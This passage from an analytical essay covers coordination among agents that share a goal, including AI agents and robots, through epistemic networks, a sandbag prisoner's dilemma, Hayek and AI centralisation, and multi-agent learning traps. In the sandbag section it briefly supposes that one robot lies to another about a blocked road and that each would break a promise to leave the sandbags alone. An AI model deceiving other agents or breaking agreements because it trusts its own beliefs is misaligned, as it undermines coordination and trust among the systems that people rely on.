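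Rosenstock and colleagues then varied the size of the group, the size of the batches and the gap between the drugs, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. Sparse networks kept their advantage only where learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches and nearly equal options. In other settings, having fewer connections only slowed everyone down. If the new drug worked 55 per cent of the time, for example, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,000 would be misleading, so there would be few misleading results for a sparse network to keep from spreading. The preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, was blunter than the published version and called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

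Each doctor also prescribes the drug that looks better today and ignores what her colleagues would learn from a trial of the other, but a team needn't work this way. Its members could share every result and still agree that two of them will keep testing the new drug for a fixed period, whatever they come to believe. A run of unlucky results then couldn't end the testing early. Some patients would get what looked like the worse drug, but the group wouldn't have to withhold results from anyone. This arrangement uses a distinction that Kitcher discusses, between believing a theory and working on it, which allows agents with the same beliefs to do different work.

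### Copies of the best solver

People often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 as proof that diverse groups beat groups of the most able. In their model, problem-solvers look for the best of many options, and each has a different way of getting from one option to a better one. When one gets stuck, another takes over from the same point. Hong and Page assume that, for every option except the best, somebody in the population can find an improvement. They show that if the population is big enough, a large enough random group outperforms an equally large group of its best individuals.

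The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is nearly trivial. In a big enough population, the top individuals are all copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. The random group contains everybody's methods and, by assumption, never gets stuck. The theorem has little bearing on real teams, whose best members aren't identical. But identical agents are plausible when the agents are robots or computer programs, since a company can easily run many copies of its best one.

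Hong and Page's solvers also agree on which of two options is better and differ only in how they search. Without that agreement, one solver could undo another's improvement and keep the relay from making progress.

### Two robots and one pile of sandbags

Kitcher's researchers can each act on their own beliefs without interfering with each other, except that too many occasionally choose the same method. When agents depend on the same equipment, acting on different beliefs can do much more damage, even if they have the same goal.

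A river will flood either an eastern or a western substation tonight. Each substation has a wall of sandbags. Robot 1 is 90 per cent sure that the eastern one will flood, and robot 2 is 90 per cent sure that the western one will. Both have the sole objective of minimising the hours that customers spend without power. Each robot can leave the sandbags alone or move a load from the substation it thinks is safe to the one it thinks is in danger. Removing a load adds three hours of outage if that substation floods. Delivering it to the other substation prevents only two hours of outage if that one floods, because a third of the sand leaks out on the way.

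By its own beliefs, robot 1 expects moving a load to save $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5$ hours. Robot 2 expects the same move to cost 2.5 hours. The whole position, compared with leaving everything alone, looks like this:

| Who moves a load | Hours saved, as robot 1 expects | Hours saved, as robot 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Robot 1 only | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Robot 2 only | −2.5 | +1.5 |
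| Both | −1 | −1 |

Whatever robot 2 does, robot 1 expects to save an extra 1.5 hours by moving a load, and the same is true in reverse. So both move. The loads pass each other on the road, each substation ends up with less sand than it had, and customers lose an hour of power wherever the river floods. Both robots could have predicted this. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by its own standard whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had acted. Game theorists usually describe it with selfish players. Here the only difference between the players is in what they believe. (Agents with identical beliefs can also fail to coordinate, but for other reasons.)

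Sharing a goal doesn't make the robots honest with each other, either. Robot 1 thinks persuading robot 2 to stay at home would save customers 2.5 hours, so it might falsely say that the western road is blocked. If they promised each other to leave the sandbags alone, each would think it kind to break the promise.

### What sharing values means

This problem underlies the exchange between Wei Dai and Richard Ngo about *Distributed vs centralized agents*. Ngo thinks of an agent as made up of smaller agents, which can have more or less freedom. The parts of a centralised agent have little freedom, which makes the whole more efficient and consistent, while the parts of a distributed agent have a lot, which makes it more robust to unforeseen events. Ngo admits that this kind of robustness is hard to define. He uses "coalitional agent" for an ideal that would be both efficient and robust.

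Dai didn't want Ngo to call groups with shared values and no hierarchy "centralised". He thought such groups were a likely outcome for AI, because coordination is much easier when agents have no reason to lie to each other. They might form when agents with different values bargain their way to a common set, or when copies of one agent outcompete everybody else.

Ngo claimed that agents can share values without trusting each other, and gave the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together to remove him. They might appoint a leader, in which case Ngo would call them a centralised agent, with the usual weakness that an enemy can impersonate the leader or win him over. Alternatively, each citizen might value honesty for its own sake, which would let them all find out how widespread the hatred was. Ngo calls such commitments "procedural values", and a group that relied on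 them would count as distributed.

Dai rejected the example, saying that most citizens are selfish and each would prefer that somebody else took the risk, so they don't share values in his sense. By shared values he meant something more like two AIs with the same utility function (a score for every possible state or history of the world) and the same prior (their beliefs before seeing any evidence). He also doubted that procedural values were needed to explain cooperation. Villagers might put money in an unattended honesty box just because being caught stealing would ruin their reputation.

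Ngo conceded that the citizens were only the nearest real example, but stood by his claim. Two agents with exactly the same utility function might not know that they share it. Each would then rather keep resources than hand them to the other, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

A little doubt about whether a neighbour shares its objective can stop a robot from lending a crane that the neighbour would use better. The robot would save four hours of outage by using the crane itself. The neighbour would save five if it has the same objective and none otherwise, so lending is worthwhile only if the robot is more than 80 per cent sure that they share an objective. At 75 per cent it keeps the crane, and if the neighbour did share its objective, customers go an extra hour without power.

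Dai and Ngo were partly talking about different cases. Dai's bracketed condition, that the agents have the same prior, rules out any lasting disagreement over the sandbags. Robots that started with the same beliefs can disagree only because they have seen different things, so they will agree once they have told each other everything. Neither has a reason to lie, because each expects the other to draw the same conclusions from the truth as it would. But Dai's condition is much stronger than having the same goal, and, as Ngo pointed out, the agents must also know that it holds in order to act on it.

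How often that is so depends on who builds the agents. A company that runs twenty copies of one program can guarantee that they started out alike and tell each of them so. Ngo's worry applies more strongly to programs from different suppliers, or to a message that may come from an impostor. Ngo is right on the narrower point that identical values are not enough for trust.

### Settling a dispute without a ruler

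A dispatcher could end the conflict over the sandbags by overruling one robot. That prevents the worst result for both, in which the loads pass on the road, but the dispatcher may still be wrong about the river. Without evidence of its own, it would do no better than a coin toss at choosing which robot to overrule. Each robot would then expect to lose half an hour, since it has an even chance of gaining 1.5 hours or losing 2.5. That is better than continuing the conflict, but both robots estimate that leaving the sandbags alone would be better still.

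Pooling evidence works best when the robots disagree because they have seen different things. Suppose both began with even odds. Robot 1 has since read two gauges that each favour an eastern flood by nine to one, and robot 2 has read one that favours a western flood by the same amount. If the gauges are independent, one reading on each side cancels out, leaving odds of nine to one for the east, or 90 per cent. Moving sand to a substation is worthwhile if the chance of a flood there is above 60 per cent, so both robots should move it east. To reach this answer, they need to exchange their readings and not just their conclusions. Robot 1 alone would put the chance of an eastern flood at 98.8 per cent and robot 2 would put it at 10 per cent. If they averaged those figures, they would get 54 per cent and wrongly leave the sand where it is.

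Robots that pool their readings can also go wrong by counting the same gauge twice or by not believing each other. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports simulations in which agents gave less weight to their neighbours' evidence and took longer to reach the truth as a result. Pooling also doesn't help if the robots disagree about what the readings mean. For example, Robot 2 may think that the eastern gauges always read high after heavy rain, so the two robots can expect different floods from the same three readings.

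In that case the robots can bet influence over the decision. They begin with equal weight and agree to act on the weighted average of their beliefs, which puts the chance of an eastern flood at 50 per cent. Each then forecasts something they will both soon observe, such as whether the river will pass a certain bridge by six o'clock. Robot 1 says 80 per cent and robot 2 says 40. If the river does pass the bridge, robot 1 gets twice robot 2's weight, because it gave twice the probability to what happened. The weighted average for an eastern flood rises to 63 per cent, and the robots move sand east.

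Both robots would agree to this bet beforehand, because each expects to win. By its own forecast, each would finish with 58 per cent of the influence on average. Ngo proposes something similar for coalitional agents, whose parts would trade predictions in a market and bid at auction for the right to carry out a plan. The method needs a test that is relevant to the decision and comes before it. A robot that is good at predicting the river's height may be little better at predicting which wall will give way.

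Voting is quicker than pooling evidence and requires less of the agents. If five robots each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same gauge, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Voting also discards information about how strong each robot's evidence is. Suppose four robots have weak evidence, with odds of three to two, that a flood is in the west. The fifth has seen water at the eastern door, and its evidence favours the east by 99 to one. The west wins the vote by four to one, but if the robots had pooled their evidence, they would have put the chance of an eastern flood at 95 per cent.

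*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) examines agents who prefer, other things being equal, to act as their neighbours do. This preference generally made the community worse at reaching a correct consensus, and it left some communities permanently divided. To vote well, robots should therefore share what they have observed and pay less attention to what the others are doing. Ngo would reserve voting for disputes about what to value, which no later observation can settle. Agents with one objective have no such disputes unless the objective is incomplete.

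The last option is to try both plans, which doesn't require persuading anybody. If five of the ten researchers believe in each method, they can all work on the one they believe in, and the group's chance of success is 0.714, only 0.011 below the best it could do. But splitting up works badly if each plan needs most of the group. On Kitcher's critical-mass curve, if a method needed all ten researchers to reach its full chance of success, putting five on each would succeed with probability 0.5, compared with 0.7 for putting everybody on the more promising method.

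Kitcher also gives a rough test for rival theories, one of which is true. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of the two theories, and let $p$ be the chance that the true one, with enough people working on it, overcomes its current difficulties. If everyone backs the true theory from the start, the community gains $u_1$, and if everyone backs the false one it loses the same amount. If the community divides and later finds out which theory is true, it gains the smaller amount $u_2$. When there are enough people to give both theories a proper trial, dividing is better if

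$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1.$$

With $p$ at one half and odds of 60 to 40, dividing is better as long as a late answer is worth more than 40 per cent of an early one. At odds of 90 to 10, dividing is never better, because a late answer would have to be worth 1.6 times as much as an early one.

The robots by the river can't run a trial, since there is only one flood and it comes tonight. If they also have no time to compare readings or test each other's forecasts, they could fall back on a rule that neither moves any sand without the other's consent. Both would accept it in advance, since each prefers leaving the sand alone to having both robots move it. But one robot with a bad world model can then stop the other from doing something useful, and the more robots have a veto, the more likely one of them will be wrong.

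## Whether the necessary knowledge can be moved to a centre

The robots by the river could settle their dispute by comparing gauge readings by radio. Much of what agents know is harder to pass on, and a dispatcher has to direct the fleet without whatever knowledge can't be sent to it. Hayek thought every economy had this problem, but some economists now think AI is changing that.

### Four reasons why knowledge stays local

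Some knowledge is impractical to send to a centre. A repair robot's cameras may record more video in an hour than the fleet's radio can carry in a day, and somebody at the centre has to watch it. Cheaper links and software that picks out the important frames both help.

Other knowledge goes out of date before a centre can act on it. A robot may report that the water at a substation door is ankle-deep, but the water is knee-deep by the time the dispatcher's order arrives. A faster link solves this only if the round trip takes much less time than the facts take to change.

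People also know things that they can't put into words, which Polanyi called tacit knowledge. An experienced line worker may hear that a transformer is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. A microphone could still send the sound to a centre, and a program might learn to recognise it from enough recordings.

Finally, some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts or chooses. Nobody knows whether a rusted bolt will turn until a robot tries it. A customer may not know whether she prefers power at breakfast or supper until she has to choose. No link or sensor can deliver such knowledge to a dispatcher beforehand, although the dispatcher could order the trial and wait for the result.

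The resources and time needed to send knowledge to a centre, and the difficulty of putting some of it into words, all depend partly on technology. This fits Martinelli's view that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that central planning is impossible in principle.

### Two managers and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the strongest recent case that AI is lowering these barriers. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, which could represent a café chain or a dispatcher with two field technicians. They first agree who will own the assets, such as the cafés. Each then makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the proceeds, and each party's share depends on what it could have produced without the others.

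Headquarters and the two managers divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. Each party's share is the value it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the model, the two managers can't work together without headquarters. A given manager joins last in two of the six orders. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other three, headquarters hasn't joined yet, so she adds only what she can produce alone.

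Two numbers then decide who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when both cafés are under joint direction instead of only one. The local autonomy share, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that she could achieve without headquarters, using only her own café. Let the extra effort be worth 1 when she works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, her reward includes λ/6 for joining headquarters and nothing for working alone, because she has no café. If she owns her café, these amounts are 1/6 and α/2. Her reward for completing the group is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to invest if

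$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever the condition holds and may be better even when it doesn't. If a manager can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination meets the condition. If she can achieve half as much alone, coordination must make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable.

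Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that a café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge. If she can't transfer that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning the second café when it works with only the first manager. The multiplier no longer applies, and headquarters has the same reason to invest under central and local ownership. But a manager who owns her café can still earn something from it without headquarters, so local ownership is better. This is their version of Hayek's argument. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own it together with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

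They also consider a headquarters that receives more information than it can use. With $N$ managers and the capacity to process only $K$ cafés in time, central ownership is better if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

For twenty cafés and an α of 0.2, the multiplier must exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can process all twenty, but about 4.9 if it can process only five.

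AI could make it easier to move knowledge to a centre and to process it there. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that it makes written records easier to use, learns unspoken skills from transcripts and eye movements, and finds patterns that no person knew. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, whereas recent models can take in hundreds of pages or more at once.

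### What is left when nobody bargains

Members of a team all have the same payoff, so they don't bargain over the proceeds. Each member's reward for extra effort is the full effect of that effort on the shared objective, regardless of who owns the equipment.

Suppose λ is 3, α is 0.5, and a manager's extra effort is worth 3 to the complete group. Under the bargaining rule, she receives 1.5 of this if headquarters owns both cafés and can use her knowledge. She receives 1.17 if headquarters owns them but can't use her knowledge, and 1.42 if she owns her own café. If she shared the group's objective, she would count the full 3 in every case. Ownership would no longer affect her effort, so the reasons for both central and local ownership would disappear.

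The model also doesn't compare the quality of central and local decisions. Once everyone has reached a bargain, the complete group has the same assets and knowledge under either arrangement, and the same efforts produce the same output. A company therefore can't use the condition λ > 1 + 3α to determine whether a dispatcher would send its robots to better places.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim that AI allows more knowledge to be moved and allows one decision-maker to process more of it. Both claims still matter to a team because, if both are true, a centre can use a larger share of the agents' knowledge. A report the centre has no time to read is worth no more than one that never arrives. In the voltage regulator example, a centre that received every report but could use only half of them would do better than separate robots when the coupling is 4 and worse when it is 1.

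But knowledge that can move to a centre can often move to the agents too. The economist Avi Goldfarb makes a similar objection in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He points out that much tacit knowledge is at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains. A franchise manual already sets out many of the local tasks. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts that only a large chain could once afford, and she might then manage without the chain. Goldfarb also notes that online platforms such as Shopify provide shared tools to many small sellers, who still make their own business decisions.

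Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility. They think a centre will still have the advantage where coordination matters a great deal, but their argument relies on the bargaining model. When separate robots received the same reports as a centre, they performed at least as well as it did at any strength of coupling, so a team's remaining reasons to prefer a centre are practical, such as sending fewer messages.

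### Cookies, satellites and Mars

The evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer traffic. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores by satellite to head office, where staff decided which goods each store would stock, and how many.

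They also cite figures on the size of firms. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across industries, firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

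The two retail chains are direct evidence that better information led firms to move decisions to the centre. The figures on size are weaker evidence, since a large firm can leave decisions to its divisions, as Alfred Sloan's General Motors did. Sales figures are also unusually easy to centralise because they are already in numbers and take little effort to send. We can therefore learn little from these cases about tacit knowledge or knowledge that arises through action. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim only that the evidence is consistent with their argument, and nearly all of it predates the powerful AI they have in mind. They do mention a trial in which the AI company Anthropic let a model make every key decision for a small online shop, which failed to make a profit.

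They also expect some decisions to stay local. People may remain better at reading faces, handling objects and dealing with rare cases with little data, such as an unusual X-ray. Even if AI made every decision, a drone in combat might have to respond within milliseconds, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions that take minutes to arrive. AI agents would also meet situations that no contract had foreseen and need the authority to deal with them. The law may require human oversight, and many people would want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine could do it as well.

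Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI and communications improve. This is plausible for rare cases, where more data should help, but less plausible for delay. Better AI won't make a signal reach Mars any sooner, and a more capable rover could do more in the time it spends waiting for one.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In reply to the hope for AI planning, Acemoglu cites the famine of the early 1930s, in which about five million Ukrainians died. He argues that Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine but used that information to extract as much grain as possible. This is an objection to concentrated power, and it would apply even to a planner who knew everything.

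Acemoglu also doubts that a language model could handle knowledge that, in Hayek's words, "cannot enter into statistics", but a model can read the separate reports behind the totals. His better argument is that Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as using it. He adds that the few large companies leading AI development are themselves centralising information. He therefore thinks that keeping decisions dispersed may require regulation, whereas Hayek's followers usually trust the market to do it.

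*AI won't fix central planning*, a March 2026 Cosmos Institute essay by Alex Chalmers, goes further into tacit and newly created knowledge. Chalmers describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, speech rhythm and behaviour at earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues. Chalmers admits that a model might learn to reach the same verdict from video, much as programs learned to drive, but argues that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, while the manager has to interpret another person's intentions. Chalmers does little to demonstrate this difference, and Polanyi had also used driving as an example of a skill that theory couldn't replace.

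Chalmers's point about data is stronger. Somebody has to decide what to record, and if they leave out the handshake, nobody can learn from the data that it mattered. The bank manager can notice something unexpected and ask another question straight away. A centre could ask her to put that question, but only once it suspected something was missing, and it would then have to wait for the answer.

Knowledge that comes from action is the hardest for a planner to obtain in advance. When Sony was considering the Walkman, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979, over the rest of the company's objections. Chalmers argues that people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed, so earlier data could not have revealed the demand.

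The Morita example is good evidence that somebody has to act before knowing the result, but it gives little reason to think a centre can't do this, since Morita was at the top of the company and overruled his colleagues. A team could also order some members to try things that look unpromising. Separate decisions have an advantage here only if they lead to trials that a central planner would have missed, which is more likely when the agents have different world models.

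Delegating choices to AI agents can also move the knowledge problem instead of solving it. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent trade its place in the repair queue with other customers. The agent can respond to an offer within a second, but it needs information about what the hospital wants. The staff may discover only after a bad night that they needed the laundry more than the second lift, so the agent lacks the same information the dispatcher lacked before. The agent also makes too many decisions for the staff to check each one, so they need some other reason to trust it. A repair fleet with a single stated measure needs less information about its owner's wishes, but it has the same problem whenever the measure turns out to be incomplete.

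### New local knowledge inside AI agents

Twenty copies of one AI program start with the same knowledge, but they soon have different information to share. A language model works from its context, the text it can process at one time, which has a maximum length. *Silo-Bench* (2026) uses the term "information silos" for cases where each agent has only part of the information and must coordinate with the others to get round this limit. Designers also create differences deliberately. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) explains that the instructions for each agent's role determine what information it starts with, so whoever writes them has to work out what each agent will need. The agents then read different files and see the results of different actions.

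An AI agent's memory is still easier to move than a bank manager's, because a program can copy its text exactly. The difficulty is reading it all. If twenty agents each produce 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in a day, they produce four million in total. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the largest contexts in 2025 at about one million tokens. An orchestrator with that much context would have to rely on summaries, which can lose the decisive detail, as Hayek argued statistics do, or search the records, which requires knowing what to look for.

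*TeamGym* (2026) distinguishes knowledge that agents fail to communicate from knowledge they fail to notice. It uses three conditions. In the first, a single model receives all the pivotal pieces of information for a decision. In the second, the same pieces are divided among several agents. In the third, the agents receive longer source documents that contain those pieces. Comparing the first two conditions measures what the group loses in communication. Comparing the second and third measures what the agents lose by failing to find the important facts in their own documents, and a better link to the centre can't recover facts that no agent noticed.

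Even an agent that has noticed a fact may not realise others need it. *Consilience* (2026) describes the "hidden profile", a problem used in social psychology since the 1980s. In this problem, the facts that every member of a group knows favour a plausible but wrong answer, while the facts that only individual members know reveal the right one when the group combines them. Groups of people tend to discuss the facts they already share, and groups of language models make many of the same mistakes.

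Agents could also send much less than their full knowledge. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) considers agents that tell each other only which action they propose to take. This would be enough for the two voltage regulators. With a coupling of 1, each robot proposes a setting halfway to its target, so its neighbour can double the proposal to recover the target exactly. The robots with the sandbags would need to send more, because they have to compare the strength of their evidence.

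### How much a perfect plan has to reveal

Agents may be able to state everything they know and still have too much of it to send. Suppose two jobs remain at a substation. Robot 1 saves ten hours of outage if it does both and nothing if it does only one. Robot 2 has time for one job and saves six hours with either, so robot 1 should do both. Now suppose the company sets a price in hours for each job, and each robot takes the jobs that save more hours than they cost. Each price must be at least six to stop robot 2 taking a job. The two jobs together then cost at least twelve, so robot 1 turns them down as well, and the company needs a separate price for the pair.

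Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that always finds the best division of a set of items among agents must also reveal supporting prices, at which each agent would choose the share it is given. These prices may differ between agents, and every bundle of items may need its own price.

The agents can't be sure they have found the best division until they have ruled out all the others. Each agent knows only what the bundles are worth to itself, so the messages must put an upper bound on how much each agent could gain from every bundle it doesn't get. These bounds act as prices. In a survey chapter, Segal describes the same process as asking each agent to check that the proposed outcome is the best one within its budget.

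A set of $n$ items contains $2^n - 1$ bundles, which is over a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal show that if the bundles' values are unrestricted, the agents must communicate at least as much information as one agent's complete list of values.

The agents in this proof report truthfully and the goal is the highest total value, so the result applies to a team. It applies whether a dispatcher collects the reports or the agents reach an agreement themselves, because both require finding the prices. Prices can save communication, as Hayek rightly argued, but they save very little in the hardest cases.

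Faster machines help less than one might expect. Nisan and Segal wrote that a billion numbers were too many for any human or machine to communicate. A connection carrying a billion bits per second could now send a billion 32-bit numbers in about half a minute, but it would need more than a thousand years to send the numbers for 60 items.

Accepting a good division instead of the best one doesn't always make the communication manageable. If an extra item never lowers the value an agent gets, two agents can reach at least half of the best total value by giving every item to the agent that values the whole set more. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing any larger share takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

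The agents need far less communication if somebody knows in advance that the problem has a simpler structure. If the items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, a single price for each item is enough. If the items are identical, the agents can get close to the best total with very few messages, even when there are many items. The crane-hours were an easy case of this kind. Diminishing returns alone don't make an exact solution easy when the items differ.

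Real repair jobs may be much simpler than the worst case. If the value of a set of 30 jobs depends only on the value of each job and how each pair interacts, a robot can describe its values completely with 465 numbers. The company could learn from experience which jobs interact, and this knowledge would change more slowly than the damage after each storm.

### A planner that already has the local knowledge

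*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a simulation in which a planner easily outperforms two markets, an ordinary one and a "meta-market". Each simulated economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, works out how much each sector must produce to supply the others, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to their profit margins, and prices rise when demand exceeds supply. The meta-market has smoother prices and more reserve supply. A separate program scores the results on eleven measures, including unmet demand, inequality and pollution.

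Across ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market. The planner also did best in 100 further economies, and an automated search found no conditions under which either alternative did better.

Fernández Salguero warns that these results don't establish that planning is better, and he lists several ways in which the simulation favours the planner. Only the planner uses the table of how much each sector needs from the others. The simulation assigns firms to sectors at random and doesn't let new ones enter. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm. The planner, unlike the markets, has a rule to raise the supply of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand, which closely matches one of the judge's main measures. The program also sets the planner's score for rights violations to zero. Most of the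 economies he reserved for a final test came from the same families as those used earlier.

The planner also receives a slightly inaccurate average of the hidden local information from each region. Hayek argued that a centre couldn't obtain this knowledge, so a simulation that gives the planner this knowledge can't test whether he was right. The simulation does offer some support for Lange's view that computing isn't the main obstacle. In a separate test, a computer solved the basic equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

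Fernández Salguero says that, despite his paper's title, he didn't test polycentric planning, in which several centres would each make some of the decisions. He proposes a version with regional and sectoral planners that have their own observations and exchange prices, bids or negotiated contracts. The existing simulation also has no team, because its firms respond to profit margins and only the planner pursues social aims. It therefore doesn't test how well agents would do if they shared the planner's objective but decided separately.

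## When agents with one goal still fail to coordinate

Agents can want the same result, tell each other the truth and agree about how the world works, yet still do badly when they decide separately. These failures are the best technical case for centralised control. Better incentives can't fix them, and unlike the conflict over the sandbags, they don't come from differing beliefs.

### Three ways to restore a line

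Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a dead power line. Each must choose procedure A, B or C without knowing the other's choice. If both choose A, they save 11 hours of outage. Matching on B saves 7 hours, and matching on C saves 5. If one chooses A and the other chooses B, the line burns out and customers lose 30 hours. Any other mismatch achieves nothing. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game because both players get the same payoff as each other in every outcome.

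| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B | Partner uses C | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Use B | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| Use C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

If the robots don't know these values, they have to learn by practice. Each robot starts by trying the procedures at random and keeps a running average of the hours each procedure saves. The averages approach those in the last column, so both robots begin to favour C. C then looks even better to each robot because its partner uses it more often. The robots settle on C and save 5 hours instead of 11.

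Neither robot can then improve the result alone, because using A while its partner uses C saves nothing. The two switches and the sensors that needed two bearings had the same kind of trap. In this game, though, the robots can start outside the trap and still end up in it through ordinary learning.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a nearly identical game, the climbing game. The only difference is that one mismatch between B and C pays 6. Their learners also begin by matching on C, for 5. One then discovers that B pays 6 while its partner uses C, and switches to B. The partner switches too, because matching on B pays 7. They stay there and never reach the 11 for matching on A, because a learner that tries A while its partner uses B gets −30.

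More information made little difference. Some of Claus and Boutilier's learners recorded only their own actions and rewards, while others also watched their partner and learned the value of every pair of actions. These better-informed learners could discover that A with A gives a reward of 11, but they still judged A by how likely they thought their partner was to use it, and knowing the rewards gave neither learner a reason to expect A from the other.

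Later algorithms have the same problem. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test and reports that many algorithms get stuck at safer outcomes. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) traces this to the start of training, when programs act almost at random, partly because designers want them to explore. Each program therefore learns what works with an almost random partner.

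Christianos and colleagues address this by having each agent optimistically value an action as if its partner will respond in the best possible way, which makes A worth 11, B worth 7 and C worth 5. This is reasonable in a team because the best outcome for one member is the best for all. They report that their algorithm found the best outcome in all 21 distinct two-action games in which both players prefer the same outcome.

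However, optimism alone doesn't help agents choose between equally good options. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two pairs of matching actions each give a reward of 10, and mixing the pairs brings a penalty. Purely optimistic agents did poorly because they couldn't tell which pair their partner was aiming for. Agents that weighted their optimism by what they expected their partner to do reached one of the best outcomes every time.

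Playing safe can also be the right choice. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two agents on a grid whose best meeting place is next to positions with a penalty of 10. A less valuable meeting place is safer, and learners that considered only average rewards tended to settle there. Optimistic learners did better, but their advantage depends on how often agents make mistakes.

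In the power-line game, suppose each robot sometimes carries out the wrong procedure, and is equally likely to use either of the other two. Aiming for A is better if each robot errs less than about 18 per cent of the time. Above that rate, both should aim for C. A central controller would have to make the same calculation, since the robots would carry out its orders just as unreliably.

### One instruction

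A dispatcher can solve the original problem by telling both robots to use A. Nobody has to supervise them after that, because a robot that expects its partner to obey will save 11 hours by using A, lose 30 by using B and save nothing by using C.

The robots don't need to be certain that the message arrived. Suppose a robot that missed it would choose at random. Its partner should still use A rather than C if the chance that the first robot received the message is above 8/19, or about 42 per cent.

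The robots can coordinate without sending messages if they agree on a convention beforehand. For example, they could always choose the match with the highest value and break ties alphabetically. This rule works in every game of this type, even ones nobody foresaw, as long as both robots know the values and use the same names for the procedures.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that games with a shared goal are easy for a central planner because it can treat each pair of actions as a single action and pick the best pair. Separate learners may learn the value of the best outcome without learning which of several equally good pairs their partner is aiming for. They need a small amount of shared information, which either a dispatcher or a rule can provide.

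### An action that doubles as a message

Sometimes agents need to agree on something more complicated than a choice among three procedures. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) gives a small example with two controllers and one cost function.

Imagine an upstream robot that can measure the voltage error on a line exactly, but uses a lot of fuel to change it. A downstream robot can correct the error without using any fuel, but has a noisy meter. If the initial error is $x_0$ and the upstream robot changes it by $u_1$, the new error is $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. The downstream robot reads $x_1$ plus noise and subtracts a correction $u_2$. The company wants both robots to minimise

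$$\mathbb{E}\big[k^2u_1^2 + (x_1-u_2)^2\big],$$

where $k$ sets the importance of the upstream robot's fuel. Suppose $k$ is 0.1. The initial error and the meter noise follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 10 volts and 1 volt.

Under a linear rule, each robot multiplies its reading by a fixed number. If the upstream robot does nothing, the downstream robot can remove most of the error, but its inaccurate meter leaves an average penalty of 0.99. If the upstream robot removes the whole error itself, the penalty for its fuel is 1. The best linear rules also give an average penalty of about 0.99.

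A different rule costs less than half as much. The upstream robot changes every positive error to exactly +10 volts and every negative error to exactly −10. Errors of 7 and 13 volts both become 10. When the downstream robot's meter shows 9.2 volts, it can be practically certain that the true error is 10, so it subtracts exactly that. Almost no error remains, and the upstream robot's fuel costs

$$2\left(1-\sqrt{2/\pi}\right) \approx 0.404.$$

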